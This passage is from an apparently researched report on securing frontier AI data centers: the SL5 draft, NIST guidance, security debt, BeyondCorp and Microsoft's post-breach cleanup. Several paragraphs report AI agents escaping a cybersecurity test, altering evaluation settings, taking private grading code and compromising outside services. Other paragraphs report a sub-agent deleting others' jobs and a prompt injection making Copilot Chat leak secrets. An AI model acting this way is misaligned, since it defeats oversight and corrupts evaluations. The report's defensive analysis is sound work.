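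The terms of that deal make expensive building work unlikely. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, citing SpaceX's securities filing, reports that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 but that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. A tenant has little reason to pay for shielding in a hall it might have to leave in three months. Software protections suit this arrangement much better because the tenant can take them along. Anthropic's ASL-3 requirements for companies that host its models presumably cover SpaceXAI.

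A lab that moves into a used hall also takes on risks from previous users. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, and that accelerators that don't clear their memory properly can expose one customer's data to the next. The lab would need to check or replace the firmware on every machine before loading any weights. It should do the same in a new hall, but there the risk comes only from suppliers.

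### What "purpose-built" has meant

Companies often describe their campuses as purpose-built. Crusoe (2025) called Abilene a "purpose-built AI data center" when the first phase opened, and Macquarie used the same word for Theseus. The purpose in both cases is computing capacity. Anthropic is investing $50 billion in data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, which it described as custom built "with a focus on maximizing efficiency for our workloads". It said it chose Fluidstack because the company could deliver gigawatts of power quickly. Neither Anthropic nor Macquarie mentioned protecting the sites from spies.

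A site described as new may reuse an older building. xAI wrote that Colossus had been "built from the ground up in record time", while Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes the conversion of a former Electrolux building. Both may be accurate if xAI meant the computers rather than the building, but the building matters a good deal for security. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, and estimates that the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips were running by September 2. Four months leaves very little time to X-ray components or seal every pipe and cable that crosses a wall. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* describes another reused site, a former coal plant on Lake Ontario where Fluidstack leases buildings where Claude reportedly runs.

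Crusoe has given one of the few public descriptions of physical protection. Its chief executive said in early 2025 that a fully loaded 18-wheeler could drive into the perimeter without doing any damage. Such a barrier would stop a truck bomb or a crude break-in, and it matches the outermost and probably easiest layer of the perimeter in the SL5 draft standard. It would not protect against signals leaking from the equipment, compromised parts or a technician working for another government. The chief executive did not know of any intelligence agencies being involved but said a partner might have brought some in.

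A company's silence about shielding is weak evidence that its data halls lack it, since the company might not want to prompt a foreign intelligence service to try something else. But a company can describe its protections in general terms without helping an attacker much, as Anthropic did when it published its ASL-3 controls. A builder that had spent heavily on defending against states would also have customers and a government that would like to hear about it.

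Security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic around SL3, below the levels meant to defend against states. By the time the *Financial Times* reported the reviews, OpenAI had been running models at Abilene for over a year and Anthropic had been using New Carlisle for about a year and a half. The ratings cover whole companies, including laptops and offices, so one data hall could be much more secure than its company's rating. Even so, the ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that moving into a new campus solves the problem.

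### When builders fixed the designs

Most of these campuses were probably started too early to follow any standard written for AI. Microsoft began clearing land at Fairwater in Wisconsin in July 2023, the year before RAND published its five security levels. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first clearing at that site to February 2024, and its *Meta Hyperion* gives December 2024 for Meta's site. When Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of the SL5 standard in March 2026, New Carlisle already had more than a dozen finished buildings. The owners could have followed the government's much older rules for classified rooms, but nothing in the public record suggests that they did.

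Companies build these campuses in phases over several years and change their plans along the way. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* uses satellite images from May 2026 to show that Microsoft had replaced the earthworks for part of its original design with those for a new layout of nine buildings, nearly three years after the first clearing. Epoch AI doesn't expect those buildings to open until 2028. A further 14 buildings are due at New Carlisle in the same year. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that a third building at that site had half its roof on by June 2026, which is rather late to start planning what goes inside the walls.

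The best opportunity to use a new standard may therefore be in the later phases of campuses that already exist. An operator could keep serving customers from the first dozen halls, unchanged, and design one or two of the next ones for the most sensitive work. Those halls would resemble the small secure core described above, except that they would share a fence, a substation and probably a contractor with ordinary halls. The SL5 draft's rules on Red and Black Zones would permit this arrangement.

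Microsoft has several identical Fairwater data centers under construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, so it could spread the cost of designing a shielded power entry over several sites. Those sites would also share any mistake in the design. The Wisconsin site has 120 miles of medium-voltage underground cable and about 73 miles of mechanical piping. In a retrofit, the SL5 draft would require treatment wherever any of the cable or piping crossed into a protected zone.

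### What the new sites do offer

Some features that companies chose for other reasons would help a later effort to secure these sites, and the most useful is land. Hyperion's plot is more than three times the size of Central Park. At the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage has 1,200 acres. If the plot were square, a hall in the middle would be about 1.1 kilometers from the fence. The site will have ten buildings, so most will be closer than that, but Vantage could still put the most sensitive one in the center, an option that a company that bought a disused factory in a city doesn't have.

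The security benefits of the campuses' power and water systems are more mixed. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will have their own natural gas plants, mainly to avoid the queue for a grid connection, and at least six will recirculate their cooling water. This makes them less dependent on outside utilities, which can be easy targets. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the electricity and water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts. On-site plants reduce the risk of sabotage through such a utility but do little to prevent theft of model weights. They also add industrial control systems that need defending.

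The third advantage is size, since the SL5 draft requires a lab to fit a whole training run on one site. Some campuses may now be large enough. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene holds the equivalent of about a million H100 chips and New Carlisle more than 800,000.

Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together, and the Wisconsin campus is part of that network. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the Georgia site also probably provides training capacity for OpenAI. Guo and Tomlinson list training across sites as a separate threat because it exposes internal networks to infrastructure outside the campus, where an attacker can try to intercept the traffic. The SL5 draft doesn't allow enclaves to be networked together, so Microsoft would lose much of the benefit of linking its sites if it met the draft's requirements.

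Project Rainier is also spread out. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that it extends across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and that most of its chips run finished models. Serving customers from several sites requires much less traffic between them than training across them does, but each site needs a copy of the weights.

### Federal land and high-security plans

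The US government could make security a condition of building, and it briefly began to on January 14, 2025, when President Biden signed an executive order that opened federal sites to AI data centers with security conditions attached. *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), which the Center for a New American Security published six days later, argued that the government needed to go further, because promoting domestic construction would be futile if adversaries could steal model weights. It recommended that the National Security Agency and other bodies help develop and verify security protocols for frontier facilities.

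President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the idea of offering federal land. That month the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Because of their history of nuclear work, all four have large tracts of land at a distance from neighbors, which is an advantage for a secure campus. But a commercial data center doesn't become a federal facility by being on federal land. Unless the lease says otherwise, the tenant can build the same unshielded hall that it would have built on private land.

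The administration's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, directs agencies to identify federal land for large data centers. Its security condition for the buildout is that the infrastructure be free of information and communications technology from foreign adversaries, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration then shelved its draft restrictions on Chinese data center equipment, as noted in the discussion of suppliers.

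A separate, much more demanding passage covers high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. It requires them to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of what SL5 must resist. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would write new technical standards for them with industry. Commercial developers get a looser promise that agencies will work with them to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders.

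The government wants a model protected against the strongest states while it processes classified documents. The same weights may also be running in a commercial data center not held to that standard, and a foreign intelligence service can try to steal them there instead. High-security data centers would still protect the classified documents, which is presumably the government's first concern, but they would protect the model itself only if the developer trained it there or never let it run anywhere less secure.

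American Security Project found that the agencies had still not produced the standards by June 2026, nearly a year after the plan. It also noted that no federal rule requires background checks or clearances for people with access to AI data centers, because the government doesn't classify data centers as their own critical infrastructure sector. Operators that host federal systems in commercial clouds do have to meet physical security requirements. American Security Project wants Congress to create a data center sector, with baselines for cyber and physical security. Its main concern is keeping the computers running during an attack, so those baselines might not do much against espionage.

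### Classified clouds as a working example

Purpose-built secure sites already exist on a smaller scale. Amazon opened an air-gapped cloud region, with no connection to the internet, for US intelligence agencies in 2014, and Microsoft later opened its own for top-secret work. Agencies use these regions much as other customers use the public cloud, but the staff hold clearances. Both regions show that a commercial company can build and run isolated data centers for years, install new software in them and keep demanding customers reasonably satisfied.

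The government's share of the AI buildout is also growing. In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity for federal agencies, starting construction in 2026. That is only a little more than the 1 gigawatt New Carlisle already provides to Anthropic. Amazon is dividing the new capacity among its top-secret regions, its secret regions and a third group that isn't air-gapped, so the air-gapped part will be smaller than the total.

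Amazon's and Microsoft's classified regions are most comparable to an AI lab when the lab is running finished models. An agency analyst who sends a question to a model inside a classified region is doing more or less what RAND's SIDC is meant for. Training a frontier model takes far more chips in one place and hundreds of researchers who constantly change the code. Intelligence agencies can also rely on government background investigations, which a private lab can't simply order for its staff. Amazon and Microsoft have shown that isolation is practical at scale, but not that anyone can do frontier research under it.

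### What a builder could be held to

NIST's draft on AI data center security is the nearest thing so far to the standard that the Action Plan called for. Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and divide an AI data center into four zones. The access zone deals with users and the outside world, the management zone runs the system, and the other two hold the computing and the data. They then go through the threats to each and suggest remedies:

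- guard and monitor the gateway through which requests reach the model
- log activity and watch for unusual access to data and weights
- check every user, device and program continuously, whatever network it is on
- use hardware that verifies software before running it, and confidential computing
- require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service
- design training so that it can carry on when parts fail
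- build security and compliance checks in from the beginning

The last item supports the argument for new sites. Guo and Tomlinson expect security by design to reduce the cost of fixing problems, the risk of breaches and the burden of maintenance. They give no figures, and the principle applies equally to a new software system in an old hall. The draft says only that "some high-security" data centers can limit the data entering and leaving, though such limits are among the more important defenses against weight theft.

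An inspector would find it hard to fail a campus under NIST's draft, which has no levels, thresholds or required tests and describes its recommendations as basic. The draft focuses on the computing environment, so it leaves out what a builder has to settle first, such as the site and the building. NIST took comments until September 25, 2026, and plans to use the results as groundwork for guidelines.

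The draft is voluntary for private companies, but it may become mandatory for some of them. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications were incorporated into procurement rules and contracts. Federal contractors now have to implement one of them, a catalog of security controls called SP 800-53. The firm sells help with commenting on NIST drafts, so it has some interest in making the subject seem urgent, but the precedent is real. By law, NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. The military and intelligence data centers in the Action Plan would therefore need a separate decision before they had to follow the draft that the plan led to.

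In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a gap analysis of common standards that builders can use in the meantime, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It examined how well they fit a data center that trains frontier models. To keep the problem manageable, it assumed one owner and one tenant, but few of the campuses in the table have just one of each.

One gap is in the network. Companies usually inspect traffic where it enters and leaves, and most standards assume this. In a training cluster, the great majority of traffic passes between accelerators inside the building, too fast to inspect practically. An intruder who gets into that internal network may be able to move around without its traffic being inspected. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, an account of a report by Lava Labs, adds that the links between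 accelerators are often unencrypted and poorly monitored.

Another gap concerns the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server's motherboard that lets administrators restart the machine, change its startup settings and update its firmware remotely. It runs independently of the operating system, so security software on the server may not notice an attack through it. Someone who took over the network connecting these controllers could reach thousands of machines at once. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating this network and treating it as one of the most sensitive in the building.

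The standards also don't treat checkpoints as a special asset, although each one is a portable copy of the model, saved by the training software in case of a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to protect checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems. It also wants response plans for stolen weights and sabotaged training runs, because stopping a cluster to investigate is so expensive that staff will hesitate to do it.

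The SL5 draft proposes starting from the strictest set of controls in the SP 800-53 family and adding a supplement for AI clusters. NIST wrote a similar supplement for supercomputers and intends to build on it, so the two approaches are likely to converge. A company that signs a construction contract in 2027 could use such a document for its servers and networks. The SL5 draft is more specific about walls, doors and shielding than anything the government has published for AI.

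### Sites abroad

States can attack data centers as well as steal from them. American Security Project calls Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026 the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. According to Brookings, the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

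Operators can defend against such attacks with reinforced construction, underground halls, jamming and air defenses. Brookings considers these costly and doubts that they would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the power supply. The SL5 draft has a different aim. A hall with perfect shielding against eavesdroppers might still have a thin roof and exposed cooling units beside it.

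The two kinds of protection can conflict. The American Security Project recommends spreading important systems over several locations so that one attack can't stop them all, whereas a lab worried about theft wants as few copies of the weights as possible. The conflict is manageable for the model itself, because a lab can keep an encrypted backup on disks in a vault far from any data center. But a lab that concentrates its training on one campus, as the SL5 draft proposes, could lose most of its chips in a single attack and wait years to replace them. This is a reason to put such a campus well inside a country that can defend it.

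Companies have nevertheless been planning large sites overseas. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there. OpenAI has active or planned Stargate projects in several countries, including Norway and Japan. Companies are drawn overseas by abundant energy, quicker permits and government money, among other things. Building near customers also shortens response times. Location matters much less for training, so a company could train its models at home and send only the less sensitive ones abroad. The president is considering a ban on overseas construction, which would remove the option of building new sites abroad.

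A foreign site's legal jurisdiction matters as much as its physical security. A host government may have the legal power to make an operator hand over data or change how it runs the facility, and Brookings notes that this is true of close allies too. Confidential computing, with keys held in the lab's home country, might limit what a cooperative operator could give away. It would be much less reliable if the host government had physical control of the building and plenty of time, because current chips aren't designed to resist prolonged physical tampering.

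The United States could set conditions before the chips leave the country. The Action Plan proposes offering allies packages of American hardware and software through deals that meet security requirements approved by the US government. CNAS had also recommended making security a prerequisite for large exports of advanced chips. Washington has less to offer once a site is running. The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines what the government owes a privately owned data center overseas, or who is liable when an attack shuts one down.

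## Does security debt move into the new building?

A better building can remove only the weaknesses that came from the old one. Almost everything a lab would put in a new campus already exists. Researchers would bring their code, accounts and the outside software they depend on, and they would want to keep working the way they do now.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against algorithmic insights, 38 of which RAND had already identified for model weights. The list gives a rough idea of which of a lab's weaknesses a new building could address. Eighteen fall into categories covering physical access, surveillance and unusual routes into a network, where walls, shielding and guards can often help. The other 26 involve software flaws, stolen credentials, badly configured systems, AI tools, suppliers and people, and most of these would work the same way wherever the lab put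 its computers.

A count doesn't show which routes attackers would choose, but RAND also asked experts how feasible each route was. The experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, configuration mistakes, former employees, staff who fall for a trick, and tampered open-source software. States can use the same openings, so the new building matters more once a lab has closed them.

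### How research builds up debt

AI researchers run many experiments, and most fail. Carefully securing code that its author expects to delete soon seems like a waste of time, so few people review experimental code. Other researchers build on the experiments that succeed, and the shortcuts in that code become part of the lab's systems.

Shared credentials often start when someone needs a job to run overnight and pastes the key to a storage account into the script, which colleagues then copy. A year later nobody knows how many jobs rely on that key, and nobody wants to change it in case something important stops. RAND's earlier work on model weights cited a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub, the code-hosting site, contain an unprotected secret. At that rate, a lab that saved 1,000 changes a day would add about 2,000 unprotected secrets a year.

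Access to checkpoints spreads for equally sensible reasons. Whoever is on call has to load the last checkpoint when a training run crashes, and researchers want older ones to study how the model changed. It is simplest to let the whole research group read every checkpoint, and those permissions tend to remain after the project ends.

Outside packages bring in other people's mistakes. An experiment may need dozens of them, each of which needs others, and installing a package can run its author's code on the researcher's machine. Maintainers release new versions all the time, so a lab can start running code that nobody there has seen or decided to run.

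The network inside a cluster is another common weakness. The easiest way to let accelerators exchange data is a flat network, in which every machine can reach every other machine. An intruder who gets into one machine can then try all the rest. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) describes a similar problem in ordinary company networks, where a firewall guards the edge and anyone who gets past it has fairly easy access to everything inside.

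OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. On July 19, according to the company, five AI agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Agents also compromised four outside services that month, as Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, and security experts responded by calling for a true air gap around such tests. An air gap around the whole company would have protected the outside services but not the research computers, which were on the same side of it as the agents. A new campus with a strong outer boundary and a flat network inside would have the same problem.

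Agents add to the debt as well as exploiting it. An agent often works with the permissions of the person who started it, and someone who is tired of approving every step may switch the approvals off. The Anthropic agent whose sub-agent deleted other people's jobs was following old instructions of this kind. A coding assistant that has read the whole codebase may also get around a lab's access rules by suggesting a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file it came from. In 2025, researchers showed that planted instructions could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, leak source code and access keys from private repositories.

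### What a move does to each weakness

A lab moving to a new building can copy its systems as they are, or it can start with empty storage and a closed network and let in each program, account and file only after someone has reviewed it.

| Weakness | If the lab copies everything | If the lab admits only what it has reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | They arrive inside the scripts | Old keys stop working, and each job needs its own identity |
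| Broad access to checkpoints | The old permissions come along | Staff have to ask again and give a reason |
| Outside packages | The same packages arrive with the same flaws | The lab drops many of them and fixes the versions of the rest, though hidden flaws may still get through |
| Flat network | A partitioned design removes it, until engineers reopen paths for software that needs them | The lab finds out which connections each job needs |
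| Unreviewed experiment code | It moves | Much of it stays behind because nobody will vouch for it |
| Agents with wide permissions | Their settings and standing instructions move | Agents start with few permissions, and their owners have to justify more |

A new site by itself removes only a few weaknesses. Forgotten devices on the office network and equipment with unknown firmware stay behind, and designers can partition the new network before anyone depends on its being open. The partitions may not last, because software written for a flat network fails on a partitioned one and an engineer can reopen a path in minutes.

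Denying all access by default helps a lab learn which permissions its work requires, because researchers soon complain when they lack one they need. Unneeded permissions in an old system can survive for years because nobody complains about having them.

Labs would be under great pressure to copy everything instead of reviewing it first. A hall with 100,000 accelerators, valued at $2 an hour each, wastes $4.8 million each day it sits idle, so a review that delayed the opening by a month would cost about $144 million. Copying first and cleaning up later would seem reasonable to the people accountable for that cost. A lab could avoid the delay by starting the review a year before the hall is ready, while researchers still have the old cluster to use. But much of that work would be a retrofit that the lab could have done without moving.

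The old site also stays in use for a while, and an intruder there might reach the new one through whatever the lab uses to transfer data between them. Employees' own devices can carry an intruder across too. In 2021, Microsoft let an employee's laptop from a newly acquired company join its corporate network without detecting that it was already compromised, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major hacks. A lab that moved without issuing new laptops would take the same risk with every researcher's laptop.

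### Google's second network

No AI lab has published an account of moving its research to a campus built to withstand state attackers, so the best evidence on clearing security debt comes from large companies that did it without moving. Google started after Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign that targeted it and more than two dozen other companies. According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, the company began rethinking how its employees reach internal applications, a project that became known as BeyondCorp.

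Google no longer trusts a computer just because it is on the office network. Under its BeyondCorp system, every request goes through a gateway that checks the user and the device. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how software sorts devices into trust tiers using an inventory built from more than 15 data sources. A laptop missing a few minor updates may lose access to some applications. One missing a critical update may reach only the services that can repair it, and a stolen one can reach nothing.

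Google's engineers first considered tightening the old network one application at a time, but decided this would be hard to coordinate and would disrupt people's work too much, according to *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017). Instead they set up a second network that enforced the final rules from the first day, and moved devices onto it as each became ready. Google was in effect building new, but in software and inside its existing offices.

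Most of the difficulty was finding out what would break. Engineers sampled traffic at the company's routers and put a program on employees' computers that recorded every connection the new network would have refused. Computers with no such connections moved automatically, and the records from the rest showed which services needed fixing. The analysis also found services that Google had supposedly shut down but that were still running for no clear purpose.

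Google took years to roll out the system that identifies each device as it joins the network, and several more before it could use trust tiers to decide where a device belonged. A director and a technical program manager led a team spread around the world, with specialists from security, networking and the departments that ran the applications. Once the web-based applications were behind gateways, more than half of the company's devices moved within a year. In the summer of 2017, about eight years after the attack, Peck and colleagues described hard cases that were still unfinished. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* credits the move's success to breaking the work into separate pieces and doing as many as possible at once.

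The hard cases were mostly older kinds of software. Some programs relied on file-sharing methods without strong encryption or authentication, and a few, such as computer-aided design tools, needed special solutions. Essential services that weren't ready received temporary exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date enforced by software. The exceptions made the system harder to understand, and staff couldn't always tell why it had denied someone access. Typing errors in the inventory and parts swapped during repairs also locked people out.

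For a long time, Google cautiously put new computers on the old network until someone had analyzed their traffic. The drawback was that employees could keep adopting software that depended on the old network. The engineers eventually reversed the default, site by site, so that everyone started on the new network and had to justify any exception.

The better inventory helped Google keep more of its devices patched. Peck and colleagues roughly estimated that the time saved on remote access easily outweighed the cost of the project. They measured devices moved and services converted, which doesn't show how much harder an intruder's job became.

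An AI lab might find the change harder. Most of Google's heavily used applications ran in a web browser and were easy to put behind a gateway. AI researchers open command lines on clusters and read huge files from shared storage, which is closer to the work that gave Google trouble. BeyondCorp also made internal applications reachable from the public internet, while SL5 would cut them off from it. Google's experience is therefore mainly useful for estimating how long it takes to find and fix hidden dependencies.

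### Microsoft after the stolen key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. Investigators tied the group to the Chinese government, and security companies link it to the 2009 campaign against Google. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge the digital passes that show a user has logged in.

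The key was a case of security debt. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this after problems hardening the systems that handled such keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*, staff had been replacing these keys infrequently and by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too. Together, the two problems gave the hackers access to nearly any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

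The US State Department noticed strange activity before Microsoft did, through an alert that its own staff had written using logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, but it still didn't know when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in March 2024. Nobody can therefore rule out that a more secure building would have prevented the theft, but it would not have retired an old key or closed the flaw that made the key so powerful. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It suggested that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

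Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it to six areas of work the following May, according to its report *Securing our future* (2024). By April 2025, the initiative had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work, according to the second progress report, also titled *Securing our future* (2025). The equivalent of 35,000 engineers were working on it when the third report, *Securing our future* (2025), came out in November 2025.

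Microsoft fixed the most obvious problem first, moving its main signing keys into specialized hardware and automating their replacement. It also deleted 6.3 million tenants, the separate spaces in its cloud that hold an organization's users and data. By July 2026 it had removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to 732,000 resources, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). Almost every employee now signs in with a method that phishing can't easily defeat. Microsoft had many unused entry points, and most of them would have survived a move to new buildings if it had just copied its cloud across.

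The work is far from finished. In November 2025, Microsoft said that its program to reduce applications' excessive privileges was 78% complete and that 72% of its services fully met its standard for security logs. It was fixing 72% of serious cloud vulnerabilities within its target time, a slightly lower share than in April, though it had widened the program to cover more of them. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that after 32 months, three objectives have reached their target state, three more are nearing completion and 12 show significant progress. In April 2025, there were 28 objectives.

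In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a second major intrusion, in which hackers working for a different state had reached sensitive corporate email, source code and internal systems. The initiative had begun only two months earlier, so the intrusion is weak evidence of whether it works. Nearly all the later figures come from Microsoft and describe work completed. Some outside support comes from Robert Joyce, a member of the board that had criticized the company, who reported in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) having seen a significant effort to eliminate technical debt.

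An AI lab has far fewer engineers than Microsoft, but also far fewer old systems to clean up, and it may be able to automate more of the work. Microsoft uses a group of AI agents to examine a service's code, permissions, network and running state together, which helps them find minor weaknesses that combine into a serious one. Its security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the agents' findings. Attackers can look for the same combinations, so leaving old weaknesses in place is probably riskier for a lab than it was a few years ago.

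### Know-how that no building holds

Algorithmic insights are a harder problem, because there is no single copy to move or lock up. A lab that cleans up its old chat messages and abandoned repository branches will miss some, and its employees will still remember the insights.

RAND newly added six of its 44 attack vectors for this reason. One is elicitation, in which a friendly stranger at a conference steers a researcher into explaining something the lab considers secret. Others include former employees, people who read a screen over someone's shoulder, and hidden microphones or cameras. These methods would be of little direct use for stealing several terabytes of weights, but they are enough to steal an idea that takes two sentences to explain. The experts considered human intelligence operations the highest-priority threat.

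Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore set out five insight security levels, separate from the levels for weights. Both sets of levels are matched to the same five classes of attacker, and each insight level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Insight level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private copies of internal test models, and software that detects intruders on important machines |
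| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, managed phones, and exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments, labeled documents, monitoring for unusual behavior, and a ban on personal devices and removable drives for research |
| 4 | Air-gapped networks, separate encryption keys for each compartment, soundproof and shielded rooms, and limits on travel and remote work |
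| 5 | Rooms that meet the rules for classified information, security clearances, no remote work, and possibly housing on site |

A compartment is a group of secrets that only certain employees may know. Compartments limit what a spy who joins the company can learn. Most of the measures up to level 3 are retrofits that a lab could start now in its current offices. If a lab skipped them and moved to a new campus, its researchers would still discuss everything with everyone, and one employee recruited as a spy could still report most of it.

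The top two levels do depend on buildings. Bandwidth limits don't stop insights from leaking, so a lab has to control the places where people see and discuss them. This requires rules on phones, windows, soundproofing and shielding similar to those for the SL5 draft's Red Zones. Level 5 also restricts the most sensitive work to isolated, shielded facilities, possibly several to keep compartments apart. RAND warns that construction, official approval and coordination with the government can take years.

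Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding and soundproofing were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, so the study is probably a better guide to what spies can do than to how much the precautions would slow researchers down. The rules for the top compartments could slow them down especially, because at level 5 nobody who works in one may have access to another, and AI research often advances when someone combines ideas from several areas.

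Many insights also lose their value quickly because other labs make the same discovery or find something better. A technique that will be common knowledge in two months doesn't justify years of construction. A lab might reasonably use level 4 protections for its weights and level 2 for most of its insights, and reserve isolated rooms for the few ideas it expects to stay secret and useful for years.

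## Can an existing site reach the highest security level?

A lab can clean up its code and accounts without moving, but fixing weaknesses in the building takes construction. To protect weights at SL5 in a hall it already uses, an operator would probably have to empty the hall and rebuild the inside, which is still a smaller job than building a new campus. Several of the other obstacles are unrelated to the building, so a lab would face them at a new site too.

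### Walls, cables and power

The land around a hall is the hardest thing to change. If a hall sits close to a street, extra shielding can make up for some of the missing distance. A listener 20 meters away picks up a hundred times as much signal power as one 200 meters away, and another 20 decibels of shielding would cancel the difference. But shielding doesn't give guards the warning time that a distant fence would. An operator with a cramped city site and no chance of buying the neighboring plots may need to move.

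Walls are easier to upgrade, because ICD 705 sets conditions for the finished room and doesn't require a new building. Agencies and defense contractors often convert ordinary office space into SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues borrow the same rules, so a converted data hall could qualify for SL5. But the operator would have to empty the hall first, while an office conversion starts with an empty room.

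Shielded racks like those in MIRI's untested design might avoid some of this work if the final SL5 standard accepts them without a shielded room.

Operators of older halls will have to redo much of the power and cooling anyway. AI racks can now draw more than 100 kilowatts, too much for air cooling, and their synchronized power surges could trip older breakers, according to *Retrofit and Modernization Strategies*, guidance from ASHRAE, a professional body for heating and cooling engineers. When builders replace the old pipes and cables, they can route the new ones through a few sealed and filtered entry points.

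Cables between buildings are harder to retrofit, because installing the hardened, alarmed conduit that the draft requires for Weight Enclave traffic would mean digging up an occupied campus. Cooling and power plants that serve several halls are also a problem, because an intruder in an ordinary hall might be able to interfere with the secure one. An existing campus has to find room for a separate plant, which a new campus can include from the start.

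### Machines and chips

Servers, switches and storage that have run for years at a lower security level shouldn't stay in a hall that handles weights at SL5. RAND wants companies at SL4 to audit the source code of their hardware, and at SL5 it limits suppliers to the company itself or an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues want staff to inspect critical hardware before its first use, which is no longer possible for a machine that started work three years ago. An operator could inspect old machines now, but it's simpler to move them to a hall that does ordinary work and buy new ones, which requires no building work.

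Chips are a problem for both new and existing sites, because labs can't yet buy accelerators with all the security features in the draft. Thiergart and colleagues also want chip companies to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, when an attacker can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Data center operators can't do this themselves. Once suitable accelerators are available, a lab can install them in an existing data hall as easily as in a new one, if the power and cooling are good enough.

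### Networks, software and staff

An operator can give an existing campus an SL5 network by laying a new one beside the old, much as Google did in software. Converting the old network is riskier because one forgotten connection, such as a line that a cooling contractor uses to diagnose faults, would defeat the air gap. A new campus should start with fewer of these connections, though contractors can add them there too. Under the draft standard, labs would regularly test their defenses by trying to smuggle data out, which is a good way to find forgotten connections at either kind of site.

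Experts also disagree about limits on outbound data, a key part of the network design. Some of those RAND consulted thought the limits were an excellent defense that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. A lab can test the limits on an existing cluster long before it commits to a building.

The software rules are strict for both new and existing sites. At SL5, RAND would accept only software that the lab wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source, which would probably rule out many of the open-source packages that AI researchers rely on. Replacing them will take a long time, but a lab can start in its existing data halls. Detecting data that a capable adversary has poisoned is an unsolved problem at both kinds of site. Thiergart and colleagues ask labs to record which version of a detector screened each dataset,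 so that the labs can scan it again when detectors improve.

The number of people with access to the model weights doesn't depend on the building. Some of RAND's experts insisted that labs cut it aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Vetting those people is harder, and nobody has shown that a private company can do it well enough.

| Layer | What an existing site would need | Verdict |
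|---|---|---|
| Surrounding land | Space for outer barriers and distance from listeners | Needs a new site if the operator can't get the land |
| Shell and room shielding | An unbroken, shielded barrier around an emptied hall | Needs partial rebuilding |
| Shielded racks | Enclosures that still let in air, power and cable | Operators can probably add them later, but need a prototype first |
| Cabling and power | Filtered entry points, hardened conduit and a separate plant | Needs partial rebuilding |
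| Installed hardware | New, inspected machines | Operators can replace it later |
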